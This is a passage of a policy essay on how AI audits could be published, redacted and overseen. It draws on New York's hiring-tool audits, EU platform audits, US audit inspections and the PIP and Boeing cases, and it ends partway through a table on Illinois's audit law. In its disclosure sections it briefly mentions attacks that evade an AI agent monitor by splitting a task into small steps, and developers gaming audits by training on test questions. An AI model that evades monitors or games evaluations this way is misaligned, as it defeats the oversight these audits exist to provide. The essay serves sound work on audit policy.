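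The ratio needs context, including the number of applicants and how well the tool picks candidates. If the tool had passed five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would also be 0.6, but passing two more women would have closed the gap. A tool that picked people by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 but be useless for hiring.

Readers may also learn little about an employer from the ratio it publishes, because employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data. Suppose the employer above pooled its 400 applicants with 1,800 men and 1,800 women from other firms, where the tool passed half of each group. The pooled ratio would be 0.96, and people applying to that employer would not see its own ratio of 0.6.

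Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, employers may also exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion. This disclosure helps only readers who can judge whether the missing data matters.

### Why a missing audit proved nothing

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a dedicated job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

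These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a public audit might not use an automated tool, or might use one without knowing about the law. It might have decided the law did not cover its tool, or it might still be looking for an auditor. It might be withholding an audit or have hidden one deep in its website, and it might send its notices by email. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", because they could count employers that complied but not employers that didn't.

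The main cause is the law's definition of a covered tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that gave the score the most weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

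The audits that employers published looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that mark. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. One would expect this pattern if employers were hiding bad results, but it does not prove that they were.

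Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. The fine under Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing. The incentive to withhold is stronger because the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply fully and still publish evidence that it may have broken a different law.

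The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other sectors may differ. But audits have remained hard to find. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. They too describe extensive problems in locating them, partly because the city keeps no central list.

A drafter could fix much of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with reasons. A missing document would then be a violation in itself. Auditors could also file their reports directly with a public register, which would stop employers from withholding unfavorable ones.

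### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had mostly waited for complaints, but few complaints could reach it. The city's helpline misrouted 75 per cent of test calls by the Comptroller's staff, and told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

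The department had also checked 32 companies that had posted audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had rarely used its own investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help.

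The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from public websites. Because the audits were public, the Comptroller could check them and found weak ones that the responsible agency had missed. But the comparison covers only companies that had posted an audit, so the rate of violations among companies that had not is unknown.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to looking for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had found.

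Enforcement may become stricter now that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. But stricter enforcement would not widen the law's scope, which the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks is too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

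### The EU's template for platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies much less room to decide whether they need an audit. The European Commission publishes a list of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every company on the list must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the company meets duties such as protecting children, explaining decisions to remove posts, and assessing the service's risks to society.

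A supplementary regulation from 2024 sets out a template for the report. For each duty, the auditor must describe the criteria, the tests and the results, and then reach one of three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied but the auditor recommends improvements.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. If the overall opinion is not positive, the report must recommend specific remedies. The company then has a month to write an implementation report, which sets out what it will do and justifies rejecting any of the recommendations. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit.

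Under the regulation, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative overall opinion, which makes the opinion of little use for comparing them. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

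The conclusions on individual duties are more useful.

| Conclusion on individual duties | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Companies did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to the content they reported and how to contest the decision. In the second round, 43 per cent of audit reports had a negative conclusion on this duty.

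The overall improvement may be real, but KPMG audited TikTok and so has an interest in the system appearing to work well. The second round also included four services that had not been audited before. Individual results can change sharply between rounds, as when Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in the first to the highest share of them in the second.

### Where auditors declined to give an opinion

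Auditors sometimes gave no opinion on the most disputed duties. In the first round, the accounting firm EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on protecting children and assessing risks to society. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains that the Commission was investigating Facebook, and EY argued that the investigation might turn up contrary evidence. EY also stated that Facebook had cooperated fully.

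Holznagel finds no basis in the law for an auditor to leave a duty unassessed because a regulator is investigating compliance with it. An auditor could reasonably worry about being contradicted later, but readers most need an independent view where there are already signs of trouble. A rule for AI audits could state that an investigation alone does not justify withholding a conclusion, and require the auditor to publish the evidence it has gathered.

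The social network X was also under investigation, but its first auditor, FTI Consulting, still audited the disputed duties. FTI found no evidence that X had assessed its risks robustly. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X was the only company with a negative conclusion on assessing and reducing risks to society, while four others under investigation received no opinion. X may well have been worse than the others, but its auditor had also looked harder, which a comparison of the verdicts alone would not show.

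Auditors were inconsistent in the second round too. X's auditor reached no negative conclusions on individual duties but gave a negative overall opinion because of the many investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of investigations. A shared template therefore makes reports easier to compare only if auditors apply the same rules.

### What outsiders learned from the reports

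Holznagel's criticisms were possible because the reports were public. The reports showed, for example, that EY had mostly copied the wording of the law as its audit criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where it had them. Under its contract, EY would not interpret the law. Facebook had defined a "timely" response to certain complaints as one within 72 hours, and EY had not questioned this.

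Other researchers compared reports across companies. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examined how eight platforms let influencers disclose paid content. The platforms' auditors found all eight compliant, although they seemed to interpret the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) studied all nineteen first-round audits and found significant problems in how auditors had verified the platforms' transparency data. Outsiders found these things without waiting for a regulator, although a regulator with full access could have found them too.

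*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described the third round on 1 December 2026, when companies had published only part of it. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, its auditor, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

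Because the findings are public, anyone can read the company's argument next to the auditor's answer, and a regulator can use two years of negative findings as evidence, but publication did not make Pornhub change its policy.

Audits under the Digital Services Act will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Platforms that joined the list in 2024 published their first audits in 2025, so ChatGPT's may not appear until 2027. The audit will check whether OpenAI meets its duties under the Act, rather than the dangerous capabilities that a safety audit would examine.

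### How much should be public?

Publishing some security findings in full would be dangerous. For example, a sequence of prompts that defeats a safeguard against cyberattacks would help attackers. This justifies withholding the prompts, perhaps only until the company fixes the flaw, but not hiding the fact that the safeguard failed.

Confidentiality can also encourage candour. An engineer may tell an auditor in confidence that managers ignored a warning, but stay silent if the remark will appear in a newspaper. US bank examiners keep their reports confidential partly for this reason. But the examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct. A private auditor has no such power, so a confidential report is much easier to justify if a regulator also receives it.

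Fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with, as New York found. Lawmakers could bar the use of published audits in court, but people whom a tool had treated unfairly would then lose some of their best evidence. A milder option is to set the penalty for withholding an audit above the likely cost of publishing it, so that employers would no longer save money by hiding a bad result.

Companies can also use published details to game the next audit, for example by training a model on the test questions. A published threshold can encourage gaming too, as the suspicious readings just below Gujarat's pollution limit showed. Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing the method and results but keeping the questions secret and replacing any that leak.

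Publishing audit results lets customers compare companies, but only if the conclusions cover the same points in the same format. It also lets outsiders catch an auditor's mistakes, as they did in New York and the EU. Few people yet know what a good AI audit looks like, so public reports help auditors learn from each other and help regulators see which methods are weak.

On balance, an audit's conclusions and the reasons for them should be public, without details that would enable an attack or identify a member of staff. Most good arguments for secrecy apply to particular facts rather than whole reports.

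### What the report must contain

Brundage and colleagues want all AI audit reports to follow one structure, covering the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The two cases above suggest some additions.

Each figure should be published with the total it came from. TikTok reported in its latest risk assessment that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this was all of the AI-generated content on the platform. Labelling that many would be a good result if there had been 80 million such videos, but a poor one if there had been 800 million.

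Auditors should state limitations beside the conclusions they affect. In its report on YouTube, EY declines to give any assurance about the design, operation and monitoring of the platform's algorithms, but it does so in a general section on "inherent limitations". A reader who turns straight to the conclusions on YouTube's recommendations could miss this.

The report should also state whose definitions the auditor used, because a finding such as "the company responds promptly" is much weaker if the company decided what "promptly" means.

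The summary should make sense to the people it is meant to protect. The Cornell researchers judged that none of the 18 hiring audits explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Most were tables of rates and ratios. Readers could have learned from one added sentence that the tool passed three women for every five men when equal numbers of each applied.

### Tiers of disclosure

The usual compromise is to give different readers different versions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. A drafter could add an intermediate version for people who need more detail than the public and can keep it confidential.

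The table applies this to an imaginary audit of a system that monitors a company's AI agents. The auditor staged 50 attacks, and the system missed six.

| Reader | What they receive | What they learn about the missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Scope, dates, version tested, assurance level, the auditor's ties to the company, each conclusion with its reasons, and the company's reply | The system missed 6 of 50 attacks, and the company has fixed the cause of 2 |
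| Large customers, insurers and approved researchers | The above, plus methods and detailed results | All four attacks that split a task into small steps succeeded |
| The board and the regulator | The full text, with evidence | The exact instructions the auditor used in each attack |

The regulator should always receive the full audit report. Otherwise, nobody outside the company and the auditor can check whether the public summary is fair. Lawmakers may need to exempt these reports from freedom-of-information requests, or companies will fear that rivals could obtain them.

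The middle tier could easily turn into HireVue's arrangement, in which readers had to promise secrecy before they saw anything. Confidentiality terms should therefore protect specific secrets and leave readers free to say publicly that a summary is misleading. The regulator, not the company, should decide which researchers qualify.

### Who may redact

The Digital Services Act lets an audited company remove information from the public version of its audit report if it thinks publication would reveal confidential information, weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. The company must send the complete report to the regulators and explain what it removed. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on a regulator having the time and will to object.

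When the company chooses the cuts, readers cannot tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing. Even an honest cut can change what a finding means. In the example above, the auditor might have written, "The system missed 6 of 50 attacks, including all four that split the task into small steps." The company could reasonably delete the second half because it would help attackers. The public would then learn that the system stopped 88 per cent of attacks, but not that one kind of attack worked every time.

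The auditor would do better to rewrite the sentence as "The system missed 6 of 50 attacks, including all four of one type, which the company has not yet fixed." Readers can then see how serious the problem is without learning the secret.

The company should be able to request a redaction but not impose one. It would mark the passage and give a reason from a short list, such as security, personal data or trade secrets. The auditor would propose new wording, and the regulator or an independent reviewer would quickly settle any disagreement. The published report would mark each cut and give the reason. The auditor would also confirm that the cuts did not make the report as a whole more favourable to the company.

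Some parts of a report should be impossible to redact, including the conclusions, the number of serious findings and the list of evidence the company refused to provide. Redactions made for security should expire once the company has fixed the flaw.

METR's experience suggests that auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may challenge fewer redactions than they should. This is another reason to give the final decision on redactions to someone the company neither pays nor invites.

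### How soon

The EU's three-month publication deadline suits platforms whose duties and procedures change slowly, but an AI developer could replace the audited model before the audit is published. A drafter could require the public version within 30 days of the audit's completion. If the auditor finds an immediate danger, it should tell the regulator at once.

The company needs a short period before publication, such as ten working days, to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues support this, as long as companies cannot influence the conclusions. The company should be able to fix a model's release date, for example, but if it wants "inadequate" changed to "developing", it can make that case in its published reply. The auditor should list every change the company requests and send the list to the regulator with the full report.

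The rule for security flaws could follow a convention from software. Researchers who find a vulnerability often give the company about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Auditors could announce the failure immediately and publish the details once it is fixed or 90 days have passed. The regulator could extend the deadline if the flaw were still dangerous, because some weaknesses in AI models can't be fixed quickly.

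### When the company misstates the findings

A company can publish an audit in full and still misdescribe it in a press release, which far more people will read. For instance, a limited audit might find no evidence of one danger, and the company might announce that "independent experts have confirmed our model is safe".

Companies can also exploit the reputation of an audit method. Raji and colleagues recount that the face-recognition company Clearview AI claimed "100%" accuracy for all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if the figure was right, it did not resolve the legal challenges to how Clearview had collected people's photographs.

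An auditor bound by a broad confidentiality clause may be unable to correct such claims. The US rule on changes of auditor is a useful precedent. The company must show its old auditor what it has disclosed about any disagreements between them. The auditor then writes to the regulator stating whether it agrees, and the company must file that letter publicly, so investors can read both accounts.

An AI audit law could work in a similar way. Any company that cites an audit in public would have to link to the published report and quote the relevant conclusion in full. If the company misstated a finding, the auditor could ask for a correction and, after a few days, publish its own. The law would override any contract that prevented this, but the auditor could reveal only as much confidential information as the correction required.

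Auditors might not use a right to speak, because an auditor who embarrasses a client could lose next year's contract. A legal duty to correct any material misstatement they knew about would be safer, because an auditor could then tell its client that it had no choice. The duty should cover only statements about the audit itself, since an auditor could not be expected to check everything a company says about its products.

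## Checking the auditors' work

Outsiders who read a published audit can spot some of its weaknesses, but they can't see the evidence behind it. Rules on who may audit don't solve this problem. Arthur Andersen was fully licensed when it approved Enron's accounts, and Gujarat's certified auditors reported false readings until someone re-checked them. A licence shows that an auditor can do good work, but not that it did so on a particular job. Someone therefore has to check the work afterwards and be able to penalise bad auditors.

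### Tools that act after the audit

The cheapest way to check an audit is to inspect the auditor's files. An inspector reads the record of tests, evidence and reasoning, and decides whether it supports the auditor's conclusion. The audited company does not have to take part. But the inspector sees only what the auditor kept, and so may miss a fraud that the auditor missed.

A more thorough check is to have a second team repeat the audit with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for AI. The company would have to preserve the audited version of the model, its settings and the relevant logs so that the second team tests the same system.

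Two teams can seem to agree more than they do. Suppose each examines the same 100 safeguards and passes 80. If both chose which to pass at random, they would still agree on about 68 (64 that both pass and four that both fail). If they actually agree on 76, only eight of each team's 20 failures are the same. An overseer should therefore compare the failures as well as the overall rate of agreement.

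Complaints can reveal things that the files don't record, such as a manager telling staff to drop a finding. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. AI auditors' staff often sign strict confidentiality agreements, so the law should let them report misconduct to an overseer anyway.

Fines deter bad work only if they are large enough to make up for the cases that go uncaught. If an evaluator keeps a client worth $1 million a year by writing a lenient report, and the overseer catches one such report in ten, the fine must exceed $10 million, which an evaluator that earns $4 million a year couldn't pay.

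Suspension is a more realistic threat to a small auditor, and California's scheme for designated AI auditors provides for it. But a regulator may hesitate to suspend one of only a few qualified firms, because the firm's other clients would have to find a replacement. A partial ban can avoid this problem. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator barred EY from taking on new listed companies and similar clients for two years, but let it keep its existing clients. The ban was a penalty for EY's audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had reported €1.9 billion it did not have.

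### How the US audit regulator inspects files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Every year, the Board must inspect audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients. It must inspect other firms with such clients at least every three years. In 2025 it inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a speech by a Board member.

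PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes how inspectors chose 64 of the firm's audits to review. They picked 48 mainly because the risk of a serious error seemed high, and 12 at random so that the firm could not predict which files they would open. A special team chose the other four to study topics such as the use of offshore centres for audit work. Inspectors concentrated on the difficult parts of each file rather than reading all of it, and looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits.

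The most serious kind of finding is a "Part I.A deficiency", named after the part of the report that lists it. It means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Deloitte had three audits with such deficiencies. In one, for a consumer goods company, it had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small.

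A deficiency doesn't mean the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors usually can't tell whether they are, because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. The Board did not classify any of the three deficient Deloitte audits as having an incorrect opinion.

The public learns only part of what inspectors find. Reports refer to the audited companies as "Issuer A" and so on, so shareholders cannot tell whether their own company's audit was deficient. Criticisms of an audit firm's quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix problems, and in March the PCAOB (2026) published further parts of one report because the firm had not done so. But investors may rely on a firm's audits for a year without knowing about its quality control problems.

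### What the deficiency rates mean

The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The rates for 2023 and 2024 come from the PCAOB, whose staff estimated some of the 2024 figures before all the reports were final. The 2025 rates come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) or from adding up its results for each firm.

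| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | – |
| Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| The Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | 34% | 26% | 12.5% |
| Firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 67% | 61% | – |

The Board does not appear to have released a rate for all firms in 2025. Among the six largest, the rate ranged from 5 per cent at Deloitte and EY to 34 per cent at BDO.

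Inspectors deliberately choose audits that are more likely to have problems, so these rates don't represent all audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits. Of the 200 difficult ones, 20 per cent are deficient, compared with 5 per cent of the other 800. That makes 80 deficient audits, or 8 per cent. If inspectors choose 48 difficult audits and 12 others, they should expect about ten of the 60 to be deficient, or 17 per cent, which is about twice the true rate.

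The published rate can also be too low, because inspectors may miss deficiencies in parts of a file they did not read. The random selections are a fairer sample, but there are too few of them to show much. None of Deloitte's 12 random files in 2025 had a Part I.A deficiency, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 22 per cent.

Comparing years is also risky, as the Board warns. The sudden improvement in 2025 has raised suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the Big Four's fall from 20 to 8 per cent. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

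The blog post suggests that the Board or the SEC may have removed findings after firms objected to them. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report. Such changes could explain why the Big Four's final reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, when the previous year's all had the same date. The author admits that this explanation is speculative, and outsiders can't check it because the law keeps such challenges secret. An overseer for AI auditors could avoid this kind of doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped and why.

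### Pressure on the Board in 2025 and 2026

The Board was nearly abolished in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved its work into the SEC. In June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that this provision would need 60 votes (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*), and senators removed it.

The SEC then replaced all but one of the Board's members and approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before. It also cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and other members' pay by 42 per cent, according to CFO Dive. PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* forecast that staff numbers would fall from 864 to 817 during the year. The Board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m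 budget for 2027*).

PCAOB enforcement fell sharply when the leadership changed. In 2025, the Board completed 28 cases over audits before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research (2026). The earlier cases accounted for $17.3 million of the year's $17.6 million in penalties. The new Board still penalises firms. In November 2026 it moved to revoke the registrations of 97 firms, its largest mass revocation, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026).

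In *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*, the Board's new chairman proposes that inspections concentrate on firms' systems for managing quality and use reviews of individual audits mainly to validate those systems. The Board member who gave the 2026 speech was hesitant, because reviews of individual audits may have done the most to improve quality. That caution seems justified, since a firm can have excellent written procedures and still do a poor audit. In June the Board also proposed dropping a rule that would require the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, as Corso (2026) reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

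The Board also faces a constitutional challenge to its enforcement powers and funding. The Trump administration has defended the Board in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025).

### PIP: the certifier who did not have to look

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. It filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, and the company closed.

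PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. According to the National Law Review, it had to audit PIP's quality management system, examine the design of the implants and carry out surveillance once they were on sale. PIP could prepare for announced visits by hiding the industrial silicone.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone, according to Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they had to act with due diligence, and to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules. Germany's Federal Court of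 Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to a problem.

Under this rule, a certifier does not have to look at the records, so it may never find the evidence that would require it to act.

French courts eventually took a stricter view. In 2018 the country's highest court threw out a 2015 ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, Reuters reported. In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence found that the company should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. The case covered more than 13,000 women, and the court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay each claimant €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

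The court had in mind a simple comparison between the gel a factory buys and the implants it makes. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants that each need 300 grams of gel, or 30 tonnes in total. If it has bought only 10 tonnes from the authorised supplier, the rest must have come from somewhere else.

A Paris appeals court also found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021 (AP, *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court*, 2021). In 2023 the court in Aix awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). France's highest court confirmed in 2024 that a certifier could be liable if it should have carried out unannounced or specially prompted inspections that could have exposed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

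The audits failed on access, because the certifier relied on what PIP chose to show it. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits, and a 2017 law made them compulsory for medical devices at least once every five years. For AI, the closest equivalent to counting the gel is comparing a developer's computing records with the training runs it has declared.

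### The Boeing 737 MAX: checkers on the company's payroll

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff supervised about 1,500 employees who did this work. Boeing paid and managed these employees, although they were acting for the FAA.

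The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's input and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but some FAA officials assessing the aircraft did not know about the changes. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

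Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. (A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.)

The first problem was independence. Boeing controlled the careers of the people checking its work, and many of them reported pressure from managers. The FAA also lacked the information to notice what they had missed. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and give them an adviser from its own staff. Managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before it delegates their approval.

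The reform has not removed the conflict. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's new arrangements reduced the opportunities for retaliation but left some, such as in decisions about pay. A regulator with few AI experts might be tempted to delegate checks to developers' staff in the same way. If it does, it should at least decide their pay and promotions itself and have its own engineers check the newest and most dangerous features.

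### An "auditor of auditors" for AI

Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to create a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and investigate failures. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation or refer serious cases to the authorities. A government would have final approval of its standards.

The Board's main test would transfer well to AI, because an inspector can see that an auditor lacked the evidence to call a model safe without knowing whether it is safe. For example, if an auditor concludes that a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks but tested a different version from the one customers use, the audit is deficient even if the filter works perfectly.

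Because there are only a few leading developers, the overseer could inspect every audit of them instead of choosing risky files. The choice of files would then no longer skew the deficiency rate, but there would still be too few audits for the rate to be very informative. A drop from three deficient audits out of 12 one year to one out of 12 the next may be luck. The overseer should therefore publish its reasons for each finding as well as the count. Hiding the developer's name would be pointless in such a small market, and 12 months would be too long to keep quality-control problems secret, because the audited model may be obsolete by then.

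Brundage and colleagues accept that the necessary laws will take time. Until then, they want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent reviews of audit quality and publish the results. The reviews could put pressure on weak auditors, but the reviewers could not suspend them.

### Should auditors pay for their mistakes?

An overseer can punish an auditor, but fines do not usually compensate people who relied on the report. Victims may have nobody to sue except the auditor. PIP became insolvent, which is one reason so many women sued TÜV Rheinland.

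Courts have long worried about how far this liability should reach. In 1931 New York's highest court decided a case about accountants who had carelessly certified the accounts of a rubber importer. A lender had relied on the accounts and lost its money. The court refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for negligence, because one mistake could then expose them to unlimited claims from strangers, but it allowed a claim for fraud.

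The argument for liability is that auditors will take more care if they may have to pay for a bad report. Their insurers would also have a reason to check their methods and charge careless auditors higher premiums. But compensation can take years, and the 2023 awards came 13 years after PIP closed.

The argument against making auditors liable is that small ones could not survive a large claim. Suppose a hospital relies on a $1 million audit of an AI system, and an undetected flaw causes $200 million of harm. An auditor held 5 per cent responsible would owe $10 million, which is two and a half years' income for a firm that earns $4 million a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where independent checks matter most. The auditors left could be big accounting firms with large insurance policies and little experience of testing models.

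An auditor may also fear that the developer will sue if an honest but critical report damages its sales or share price. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. They warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

A cap on damages is a sensible compromise. Germany limits auditors' liability for ordinary negligence at listed companies to €16 million. An AI law could cap auditors' liability at ten times the audit fee, require insurance up to that amount, and remove the cap for fraud or recklessness. The developer would remain liable for the rest, so a small auditor would not leave victims undercompensated. Auditors should have stronger protection from lawsuits by the developer, since it can defend itself publicly and ask the overseer to review the report.

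### Private overseer or state agency?

The usual reason for choosing a private body is that it can pay more than the government, as Brundage and colleagues note, which matters when AI companies compete for the same experts. A private body may also revise its standards faster than a government agency.

One objection to an oversight board is that industry could capture it. The people who understand AI audits best mostly work for auditors or developers, and many of the board's inspectors would hope to return to those employers. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues propose filling many of the board's seats with people from outside both industries and funding it from several sources.

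Another objection is that making an overseer a private body does not protect it from politics. The SEC could replace the PCAOB's members and change its budget and pay within about a year. Congress tried to make the members hard to remove, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members of an AI overseer. That would make it harder for one government to take control, but the United States seems unlikely to let foreign governments choose who disciplines American auditors.

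A state agency has clearer authority to issue fines and demand documents, and voters can hold its political leaders responsible. But it may lack the staff. Raji and colleagues point out that US regulators had too little capacity to audit algorithms in 2022, when a bill in Congress proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to help. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows that an agency with legal powers may barely use them. A state agency's leaders can also change after an election, as the PCAOB's did.

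The choice between the two kinds of overseer probably matters less than who controls the money and appointments. A fixed levy on audited developers would protect either kind from sudden budget cuts better than funding set by a yearly vote. Staggered terms would slow a takeover, though in the United States they would not prevent one. Either body should also have to publish its inspection findings, so outsiders can notice if it suddenly stops finding problems.

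## Testing one law: the Illinois audit mandate

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, though it has not created an overseer for the auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already required these companies to publish their safety practices, but not to hire anyone to check them.

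Subsection 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later training as well as pre-training, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by shifting computation to later stages. The revenue test is cruder, because it exempts a start-up with a very powerful model and revenue of $400 million.

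### Subsection 10(d), element by element

| Element | What the text fixes | What it leaves open | Who will probably fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Compliance with section 10, including the developer's duty to follow its own safety framework, and a detailed assessment of internal controls | How strict the framework must be, the period covered, the assurance level, and the meaning of "material" | The developer writes the framework; the auditor decides the rest |
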